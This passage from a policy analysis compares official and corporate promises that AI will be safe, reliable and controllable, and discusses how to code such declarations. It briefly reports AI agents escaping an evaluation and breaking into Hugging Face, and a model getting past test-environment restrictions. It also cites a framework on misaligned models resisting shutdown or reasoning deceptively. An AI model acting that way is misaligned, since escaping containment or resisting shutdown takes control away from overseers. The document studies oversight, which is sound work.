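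China's ambassador to the UN then asked for the initiative to be circulated as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). That gave it a UN document number, but it doesn't mean that any other member state agreed to it.

The G7 published its Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, on 30 October. Under the code, these organisations should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and after release, and use independent external testing as well as their own. The listed risks include models that copy themselves. Of the texts discussed here, this one has the clearest duty to verify, but it gives people outside the company no right to intervene.

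The Bletchley Declaration followed on 1 November, at a summit in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it. They expressed concern about misuse and about unintended "issues of control". They also said that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which includes safety testing. They did not agree on any particular test or pass mark.

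China has since kept to its formula. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued in July and reproduced by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, refers to "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". On 15 September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that China was working to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The authorities had released the third version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework the day before. Guo's three adjectives match the three nouns in the preamble of June 2019, which is good evidence that the policy is stable but doesn't show whether anyone has carried it out.

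In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy that treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Under the policy, developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. Users should know what an agent has decided by itself and should keep the final say. These four abilities describe control much better than the word "controllable" does, because each suggests a test. Keeping the final say with users will be hard in practice. People use agents so that they don't have to approve every step, and a user who has to approve 400 small purchases will probably stop reading the requests after the first few dozen.

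China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the authorities finish it, part of the promise to keep AI controllable will become legally binding.

### The US–China dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

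The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, whereas researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability. An American promise about SI therefore covers the chatbots people use today.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims of the US-China AI dialogue before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarised them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and providing a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted him more fully in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), where he said he expected to exchange practices for evaluating models "before their release". Exchanging practices doesn't commit either side to adopting them.

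At the meeting on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The wording almost exactly matches that of the 2023 initiative. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

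The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The second version is much weaker, because an officer could approve the start of an operation and leave every later choice of target to a machine. Being involved is also less than being in control, since an officer who sees a recommendation for two seconds and clicks "accept" has been involved.

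VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so no text settles which version the presidents meant. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits specify which decisions people must make. The unwritten agreement, which has two versions, doesn't set such limits.

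On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of their content, timetable or method.

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which had brought both men to Shenzhen, produced even less on control. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes the leaders' declaration as a four-year roadmap that covers AI governance, within a voluntary and non-binding framework. *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports, however, that the 21 economies merely commended APEC's efforts to advance discussions on AI, a topic observers had expected China to push.

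Analysts in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) were unimpressed with the Shenzhen meeting overall. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University thought Beijing had achieved its aim of dragging things out and continuing to talk. That may be too harsh on the incident channel, which could be useful even if the dialogue produces nothing else. But neither government has published a definition of a serious incident. Until they agree on one, each will decide for itself whether its own accidents qualify.

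### Who is to hold control

Xi and Trump are talking about different kinds of control. Xi wants AI under human control, while Trump opposes anything "to control or stifle" it, by which he means government control of companies. Trump could therefore reject regulation in the same week that, according to Bessent, he accepted a rule on human involvement in military decisions.

Official texts use the idea of control in three ways, all of which appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative. First, developers must keep AI under human control. Second, foreign suppliers must respect a country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws, which lets the state decide what the technology may do there. Third, the ministry opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI, a concern about *zizhu kekong*, or domestic control.

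In practice, one of these kinds of control can exist without the others. Suppose a city hospital rents its triage program from a company abroad. The nurses can stop the program at any moment, so people control the machine. The company's government can also stop it by ordering the company to end the contract, so the hospital's country doesn't control its supply. If the health ministry at home then orders a change that the nurses believe is dangerous, the state controls the technology rather than the people who watch it work.

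The US and Chinese governments currently act most, and agree least, on control of supply. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. A rule limiting China's access to such chips took effect on the day the presidents met. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Washington also wants to keep its own supply, and after the trip Trump declared that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. None of this makes any AI system easier to stop, though it arguably makes dangerous systems rarer. Bessent argued that a lasting American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but his argument is about who should own powerful AI and would apply equally to an American model that could not be shut down.

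Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, give users more control but leave developers and states with less. An organisation that has downloaded a Chinese model can inspect it and switch off its own copy, and no foreign government can take it away. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. But neither the developer nor any state can recall a copy once it has been downloaded. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it everywhere within hours, so every customer depends on the developer's goodwill.

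For control of risks, the first meaning of control must take priority. A state's power to block a product and a secure supply are both means to an end. The power to block is valuable if officials use it to keep out systems that nobody can stop, and a secure supply is valuable if it lets a country refuse a bad supplier.

### Government assessors or evaluators inside the laboratory

China and the leading American companies also disagree about who should check that AI risks are controlled. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA. Anthropic, an American AI developer, has called for independent monitors who work inside AI companies, which China has not proposed.

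The best argument for China's approach is that a regulator can refuse to allow a release. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules on generative AI, and several released major products once the rules took effect that August. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power unless the company grants it. State rules also apply to companies that would never volunteer for evaluation, including small ones, and developers can learn from a published standard what the assessor will look for. A hospital that buys an AI system can hold its supplier to a standard without access to the supplier's laboratory.

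The best argument for putting evaluators inside the laboratory is that they can notice problems in time. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, so an official who waited for the finished product would have been too late. Inside evaluators can watch a model during training, ask the engineers what surprised them, and learn of accidents that the company might prefer not to report. Testing methods also change faster than standards committees meet, and a company can admit evaluators immediately, without waiting for legislation.

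Each approach has a conflict of interest. Beijing has pushed since early 2026 to bring AI into every industry, and officials who want a technology to spread have a reason to approve it. An evaluator who works at a company's invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In September 2026 China Daily, a state newspaper, objected that joint moves by Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to moderate frontier development looked like a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The objection has some merit, but it is about who writes the rules, and it would disappear if Chinese laboratories admitted evaluators on equal terms.

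The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly favour either side. In August, according to researchers, the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Government testers working outside the laboratories can evidently catch this kind of behaviour, but thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model before they do. An evaluator inside the company could have raised the alarm earlier but could not have forced a delay. It would make sense to combine the two by giving evaluators a legal right of entry and a regulator the power to act on what they find. Neither the US nor China has proposed this. The closest item on their shared agenda is the exchange of testing practices.

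### The clauses side by side

The table lists the declarations by date. "None" in the last column means that the control-of-risks clause gives nobody a right or a means to step in.

| Declaration | Properties named | Stages covered | Duty to verify | Who may intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft AI R&D Guidelines, Japan, 2017 | Controllability, safety and security, each as its own principle | Research and development | Developers are encouraged to test in a closed setting | People or trustworthy AI systems |
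| EU expert group's guidelines, April 2019 | Robustness, safety, security, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Whole lifecycle | Self-assessment | People, under a separate requirement on oversight |
| OECD principle 1.4, May 2019, revised 2024 | Robustness, security, safety | Whole lifecycle, with retirement explicit since 2024 | No test specified | Since 2024, a means to override, repair or retire the system, with no holder named |
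| Governance Principles, China, June 2019 | Transparency, interpretability, reliability, controllability, robustness, resistance to interference | Whole lifecycle of products and services | Develop the capacity to assess safety | None |
| Ethical Norms, China, September 2021 | Those of 2019 with small changes, plus resilience and adaptability | Whole lifecycle | Monitoring and evaluation now, verifiable systems "gradually" | People may withdraw or suspend at any time |
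| UNESCO recommendation, November 2021 | Safety, security | Research to dismantling | Impact assessment | People keep ultimate responsibility and all decisions on life and death |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, China, October 2023 | Security, reliability, controllability, fairness, explainability, predictability | Research, development and application | Testing by level of risk | AI "always remains under human control", with no holder named |
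| Hiroshima code, G7, October 2023 | Safety, security, trustworthiness | Before and after release | Internal and independent external testing | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safety | Whole lifecycle | Developers of frontier models test for safety | None |
| US–China understanding, November 2026, unwritten | Human involvement | Military use | None | A person, in "any" decision or only in a "major" operation |

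## What companies, industry associations and expert groups have promised

Companies that build AI systems make much the same promises as governments, and they are better placed to keep them because they can change the systems themselves. Their texts differ mainly in how far they restrict the company's later actions. A statement of values restricts very little. Companies that sign a joint pledge usually accept specific tasks, and their rivals may notice if they skip one. In a frontier safety framework, a company states in advance what it will do if one of its most capable models turns out to be dangerous.

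All three kinds of text were not legally binding at first, but some now have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, can treat a false public claim about a product's safety as deception. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they still decide most of what goes into it.

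### Statements of values

In May 2018 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, presented four principles for AI and ranked "safe and controllable" highest. His example was a driverless car that hackers turn into a weapon. The passenger loses control to the hackers, which is a failure of security. A car whose own software failed to respond to the brake pedal would be just as uncontrollable, and Li's word, *anquan*, covers both cases.

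Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, said in September of that year that AI should be knowable, controllable, usable and reliable. Tencent's research institute later translated these terms as "available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable", or ARCC. Neither company gave a test for "controllable", so a customer could hardly hold either of them to that promise.

Microsoft's six principles, also from 2018, include "reliability and safety" but not controllability. Microsoft does call for human control, as the Chinese companies do, but in a separate document. Its Responsible AI Standard, a rulebook for its own staff, has a goal on human oversight and control under the heading of accountability. The second version, from June 2022, also turns the vague value of "reliability and safety" into three goals, which require teams to define the conditions in which a system should work, plan for failures,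 and monitor the system after release. The first goal supplies the stated conditions that the technical definition of reliability requires.

Google published its AI principles in June 2018. In the third, it promised that its AI would "be built and tested for safety". It said it would follow strong safety and security practices, design systems to be appropriately cautious and, "in appropriate cases", test them in constrained environments and monitor them after release. In another principle, it promised that its AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control". Google also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

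In February 2025 Google replaced its earlier AI principles with a new set under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It still promises rigorous testing and monitoring, and the promise is arguably firmer because it no longer includes the words "in appropriate cases". Google also replaced "direction and control" with "human oversight", which is weaker because a person can oversee a system without being able to stop it. It dropped the list of excluded applications, which was the easiest part of the old text for outsiders to check, since whether a company has a contract to build a weapon is a yes-or-no question.

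### The Chinese Joint Pledge of 2019

On 31 May 2019, six days after the release of the Beijing AI Principles, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and invited comments. The AIIA is separate from the alliance that endorsed the Beijing principles. A research academy under the industry ministry led the AIIA's founding in 2017, and New America describes the alliance as apparently "pseudo-official". Its 29 vice-chairs include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

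Under Article 5 of the draft, signatories would ensure that AI systems operate safely, reliably and controllably throughout their lifecycle. They would evaluate risks and continuously improve the systems' maturity, robustness and resistance to tampering. They would also ensure that people can supervise the systems and promptly take them over, to avoid harm from a loss of control.

The alliance's text uses wording similar to the Beijing clause but imposes a different duty. It keeps the Beijing clause's continuous effort only for maturity and robustness, and requires a result for reliability and controllability. This makes sense for controllability, because an attempt to take over a system either succeeds or fails, whereas work on robustness is never finished because someone can always think of another disturbance.

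Article 5 is also stricter than the ISO/IEC standard on controllability. The alliance's draft includes the words "promptly" and "by humans", while the standard sets no deadline and accepts another program as the controller. "Promptly" still needs a specific time limit, which depends on the system. Five seconds would be fast enough for a nurse taking over a hospital's patient queue, but far too slow for the driver of a car about to hit a cyclist.

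Some later articles would help put Article 5 into practice. Under Article 8, signatories would define duties at each stage of development and use, so that the responsible party can be identified quickly after an accident. Under Article 11, they would make principles such as controllability easier to measure and build the capacity to assess them. The draft has few means of enforcement. Signatories would "accept society's supervision", but there are no penalties, and the alliance itself would interpret the text. According to New America, it was unclear at the time whether all the members would sign a final version.

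### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They agreed to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

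A promise to hold back a model is much more binding than a promise to be careful, because the company has to give something up. The promise covers development as well as release, so a company might have to stop training a model on which it had already spent a lot of money. The companies also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, so outsiders could check whether they met the deadline.

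Each company sets its own thresholds. One company might consider a model intolerable if it gives an untrained person substantial help in making a nerve agent, while another might do so only if that help would probably lead to thousands of deaths. The same model could cross the first threshold and stay well below the second, and both companies would have kept their word. Under the commitments, companies consider input from trusted outsiders such as their home governments "as appropriate", but no outsider has to approve the thresholds. The companies also judge for themselves whether a risk is "adequately" mitigated.

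AIIA followed in December 2024 with its AI Safety Commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek. They promised to set up teams to manage safety risks, test models throughout the lifecycle, and do red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, before release. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, to be more open about what their models can and can't do, and to support research on frontier safety.

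Most of these tasks have a close equivalent in the Seoul text. The Chinese commitments, however, contain neither thresholds nor a promise not to proceed, so a company could test a model thoroughly, find something alarming and release the model anyway without violating them. This gap may matter less in China than elsewhere because the state can block a release. But it also makes a Chinese company's decision to hold back a model more likely to depend on what officials consider dangerous, which includes much political speech.

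### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its first a few days before the Seoul summit. The frameworks differ in detail but share four steps. The company describes a dangerous capability (the threshold), tests whether a model has it or is close to it (the evaluation), adds protections (the safeguards), and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable (the decision).

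Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and updated it to version 3.1 in April 2026. Its thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", are the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no protective measures. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described a new level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in additional severe harm.

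To evaluate a model against this level, testers have to turn each part of the definition into something they can measure. They might choose elections as the high-stakes context, have volunteers talk to the model, and record how many change their voting intention compared with volunteers who read a leaflet. Even a good experiment of this kind would only show whether the model persuades people. Testers would still have to judge whether the result would be severe harm, which depends on how many people the manipulator could reach and what those people would do next.

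The company uses early-warning evaluations so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches the capability threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and scores rise by five points a month. If the company tests every two months and needs three months to build safeguards, the score can rise by 25 points between one test and the completion of the safeguards, so the alarm has to be set at 75 or lower. If scores rise by ten points a month instead, it has to be set at 50 or lower.

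The company then adds safeguards, such as a filter that refuses harmful requests to prevent misuse. A filter that stops 99% of them lets through 100 of every 10,000. That may be tolerable if the requests are for misleading slogans, but not if they are for working instructions for a biological weapon. A safeguard that is enough for one threshold can therefore not be enough for another, so it is hard to judge a model's risk from knowing only that it "has safeguards".

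To decide whether to release a model, Google DeepMind uses a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and other dangerous industries also use safety cases. The burden of proof is on the people who want to release the model, who can't simply point out that nobody has found a problem. According to Flynn and colleagues, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a relevant level, and the analysis must show that risks have been reduced to "manageable levels". However, the company both makes and judges the case, and "manageable" is as open to interpretation as "adequate" in the Seoul text.

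The third version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that have reached the advanced levels for machine-learning research. At these levels, a model could speed up AI development to a potentially destabilising degree. A company can use such a model on its own code months before releasing it, so a review just before launch would come too late. The limit to large deployments is harder to justify, because a single copy with permission to change the company's security settings could do more damage than a thousand copies that only summarise papers.

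The framework also comes closest to addressing controllability in its treatment of internal use. Flynn and colleagues described possible future models that are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". The previous version of the framework took an exploratory approach, with warning levels for models that begin to reason deceptively. The third version added protocols linked to the research levels, on the grounds that companies are likely to use models at those levels in AI development and deployment.

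Even so, a framework of this kind measures mainly what a model can do, and controllability also depends on the equipment and people around it. The hospital's triage program could have a broken stop button and still be far below a critical level, because it is too weak to cause harm on the required scale. Version 3.1 added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains to catch less extreme risks sooner, but these also measure capability. A company's frontier framework therefore does not prove that its products are controllable.

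### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

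1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
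4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer improves on most earlier texts, which don't specify who has to act when a system fails. Under the accord, an investigator could ask a board committee when it learned of a problem and what it did next.

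According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which is a narrower task than judging whether they are adequate. If a company designs a filter to block half of all requests for help with a cyberattack, and it blocks exactly half, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended, although most people would regard it as inadequate. If the company never wrote down what it intended, the auditor has nothing to compare the results with.

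The accord also does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Because they know the technology best, their standards may well be practical. But each company would have to follow any strict rule it proposed, which gives it a reason to propose lenient ones.

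The four layers include no threshold and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, so in this respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments of two years earlier. Five of the six companies were original signatories at Seoul, and the accord doesn't cancel those commitments. A company can keep both promises by letting its auditor check whether it has respected its own thresholds.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but this adds no means of enforcement. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that he also described the approach as corporate "self-policing", and contrasts it with his June order, which set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Under the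 accord, the companies examine themselves and hire the outsiders who check them. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which will make it awkward for them to argue later that such a law would be unworkable.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III met about 60 people, many of them from the technology industry, at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. He urged them to keep AI under human control, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that runs discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks with the participants and published ten principles on 4 December. Contributors came from government, universities, charities and companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic,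 Microsoft and Amazon.

The companies' commitment to the Dumfries House Principles is less clear than the headlines suggested. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) claims that powerful AI companies "have put their names to" the principles, while Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος*, a Greek report, states that they signed no formal document. Newsit is probably right, since the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions participants and contributors but no signatories. It quotes George Osborne of OpenAI as saying that "we welcome" the principles, which is not necessarily a promise to follow them.

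Four of the ten headings concern control of risks. They call for prudence at the frontier, accountable power over AI, human accountability "where stakes are ultimate", and AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, paraphrases the third as requiring that humans always be in control. The heading is weaker than that because it applies only when the stakes are ultimate and requires accountability rather than control. A company can provide accountability by naming someone to take the blame after a machine has acted.

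The detail beneath the headings is stronger. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* describes a call for rigorous testing before deployment and for investment in ways to detect, measure and reduce risks. Under the principles, people must also remain responsible for decisions about killing, criminal convictions and access to healthcare. That would arguably include the triage program, since a patient at the back of the queue may not get care in time. According to Thesis9, the principles also envisage a right of appeal to a human in the most consequential decisions. An appeal would help someone whom an AI system has refused a course of treatment, but a patient having a heart attack can't wait for one and needs a nurse who can correct the queue immediately.

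The drafters also addressed absolute limits. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) repeats a passage from the Guardian about biological weapons, autonomous replication (AI systems that copy themselves without human help) and attacks on critical systems. According to the passage, limits in these areas will require international agreement, and anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable. International agreement is a reasonable way to make a limit universal, but relying on it also lets companies wait for governments, even though those at the palace could have promised that afternoon not to release a model that copies itself.

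The Ditchley Foundation said it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers would have to add testing and monitoring as systems change, the ability to intervene when something goes wrong, and clarity about who is accountable at each stage from design to decommissioning. His list is closer to a usable control-of-risks clause than any of the ten headings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads an association for safe and ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't go on deciding alone what happens. He also criticised governments for offering AI companies tax breaks and data centres while the companies themselves warn of existential risks from their products.

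### The 2026 Asilomar principles

A conference on AI in the nuclear and biological fields, held at Asilomar on 8 and 9 April 2026, produced seven principles that are separate from the 2017 list and cover only nuclear and biological security. The conference secretariat adopted them on the basis of discussions among more than 100 experts, whereas the participants in 2017 approved each principle themselves. An expert who took part in 2026, or a company that sent one, has therefore not necessarily agreed to the new principles.

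The second principle in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) is the most exact promise of human control in any of these texts. Under it, AI systems must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons". The words "otherwise cause" extend the rule well beyond the launch order. If an AI system mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and a president ordered a counter-attack because of its warning, a person would have authorised the launch, but the system would have helped to cause it. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions would probably not cover this case, because a human was involved.

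Decision-makers must also be able to review and override an AI system's output, even when time is very short and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, may distort their judgement. An override button alone would not be enough, because a commander with four minutes to decide and no independent source of information would have no good reason to press it. To make review possible, civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any AI system that supports nuclear decisions, in peacetime and in crises.

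The secretariat said militaries should deploy new surveillance and nuclear command systems only when those who want to use them have shown that they decrease the risk of nuclear use. Showing that a system does no harm would not be enough. A decrease will be very difficult to show because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no failure rate to compare before and after. Militaries would have to rely on exercises, simulations and near misses, which honest analysts could interpret in opposite ways.

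Under the fourth principle, frontier developers should assess emerging capabilities before release, consider whether they make it easier to acquire or use such weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Most large developers already promise to make these assessments in their own frameworks. Supporting stronger oversight goes further because a company would have to back rules that may slow its own products. Berke and colleagues set no threshold for when that duty begins, and describe the text as the first statement of a continuing process, open to refinement.

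## How to compare declarations with one another

To compare dozens of declarations, too many to read side by side, social scientists use a procedure called content analysis. They choose the documents, cut them into clauses and define codes, which are labels such as "security" with a rule for when to apply each one. Two people then independently code every clause, and the researchers measure how often the two agree before reporting any totals.

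Published comparisons of AI declarations often follow this procedure only in part. Some count keywords, some sort passages into themes by hand, and some fit clauses into an existing scheme. Any of these methods can leave a promise of controllability out of the results.

### Choosing the documents

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), one of the best-known comparisons, covers 84 documents. The researchers found them through four web pages that list such texts, six English search phrases on Google, and references in the documents they found. They accepted only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and they stopped collecting on 23 April 2019, a month before the release of the Beijing AI Principles. Of the 84 documents, 34 came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and none came from a Chinese organisation.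 The researchers acknowledge a possible bias towards English, but the "global convergence" they report is mostly agreement among rich countries and doesn't show whether China agrees.

A larger sample doesn't necessarily correct a bias towards English-language documents. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 documents, so a few unusual texts are less likely to distort its results. But if a search favours English, extending it mainly adds more English texts.

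A researcher can instead pick a few texts to represent the main powers. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines that he considered relevant to the international debate, and used the Beijing AI Principles for China. That was a reasonable choice for an international comparison, but *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic publications, found that scholars in China were more familiar with the national expert committee's Governance Principles and cited them more often, in 21 publications in the sample. The committee's text omits maturity, so whether "China" appears to promise mature AI depends on which document the researcher picks.

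The same problem arises with companies, because they spread their promises over several documents. In Hagendorff's table, Microsoft has a mark for safety but none for human oversight. He coded a Microsoft text of only 75 words, and the company's goal on human control is in its internal standard. Before reading, researchers should therefore decide which kinds of document count for every organisation, and they should publish a list of what they left out.

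### Cutting clauses and defining codes

Suppose a company writes, "We value safety, test every model before release and let operators stop it at any time." As one unit, this sentence would count only as a mention of safety. Splitting it into three units is better, because it contains a value, a duty to test and a power to intervene. A workable rule is to start a new unit wherever the duty changes or falls on someone else.

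Each code then needs a rule that a stranger could apply. A short codebook for control of risks might contain these:

| Code | Count | Don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection of a system or its data against attack, theft or tampering | "Social security", "secure funding" |
| Reliability | Doing what is required under stated or normal conditions | "A reliable partner" |
| Controllability | A way to observe, correct, stop or take over a running system | "Control of personal data", or managing risks in general |
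| Delegation | A choice whether to hand a task to AI at all | A stop button |
| Duty: effort | "Strive to", "continuously improve", "pay attention to" | "Must", "ensure" |
| Duty: result | "Must", "ensure", "will not release unless" | A statement of values |

Delegation has its own code so that the Asilomar principle on human control doesn't count as controllability. Duty has two codes because a declaration can mention controllability without committing its signatories to it. A declaration that mentions controllability ten times in its preamble may commit its signatories to less than one that requires a working stop command in a single sentence.

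Coders should work from the original language where they can. The official English version of China's Governance Principles, for example, would lead them to code a commitment to work toward safety as a commitment to achieve it. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, so coders need a code for "both safety and security" to avoid guessing which is meant.

### Counting keywords

Keyword counting is the fastest method and the easiest to repeat. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) applied it to 27 lists of principles in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. (This is the Yi Zeng of the Beijing AI Principles.) They mostly searched the titles of the principles, adding explanatory text where a title was unclear, and wrote a keyword list for each of ten topics. The security list had "security", "cybersecurity", "cyberattack", "hacks" and "confidential".

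They then extended the lists with word2vec, a technique that represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, based on the words that usually surround it. The researchers used vectors trained on news articles. Two words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

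A value of 1 means that vectors u and v point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the words have little in common. For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by this value and kept those above the first word whose meaning was clearly different. For "fairness", this added words such as "unfair" and "unfairness". These words help to find passages about fairness, but a program that counts them can't tell whether a passage promises fairness or complains about unfairness.

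Zeng and colleagues found that governments mentioned security more, while companies mentioned security and privacy less and collaboration more. They suggested that security and privacy might be sensitive subjects for companies. That may be true, but there were only four government texts, two from the same Japanese ministry, one from the British House of Lords and one from a European advisory group. With so few, one more could change the average.

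Zeng and colleagues also concluded that many AI companies had not taken safety seriously. Word counts can't support this conclusion, because how much a company writes about safety doesn't show how carefully it tests its products. The researchers themselves warned that low coverage of a topic may only reflect a different emphasis.

For control of risks, the main problem is their word list for safety. It includes "controllability", "human control" and "under control", but also "test", "validation" and "verification", and a document counts as covering the topic if it contains any term on the list. A company that promises only to test its models therefore gets the same result as one that promises only that people can stop them.

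Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, gave controllability its own keyword, separate from safety, security, robustness, reliability and human oversight. They extracted 521 occurrences of 33 keywords from the principles of 29 countries, using search patterns that match part of a word. The pattern for security matches anything containing "secur", which would include "social security", which Jobin and colleagues placed under solidarity. The pattern for safety would match "unsafe".

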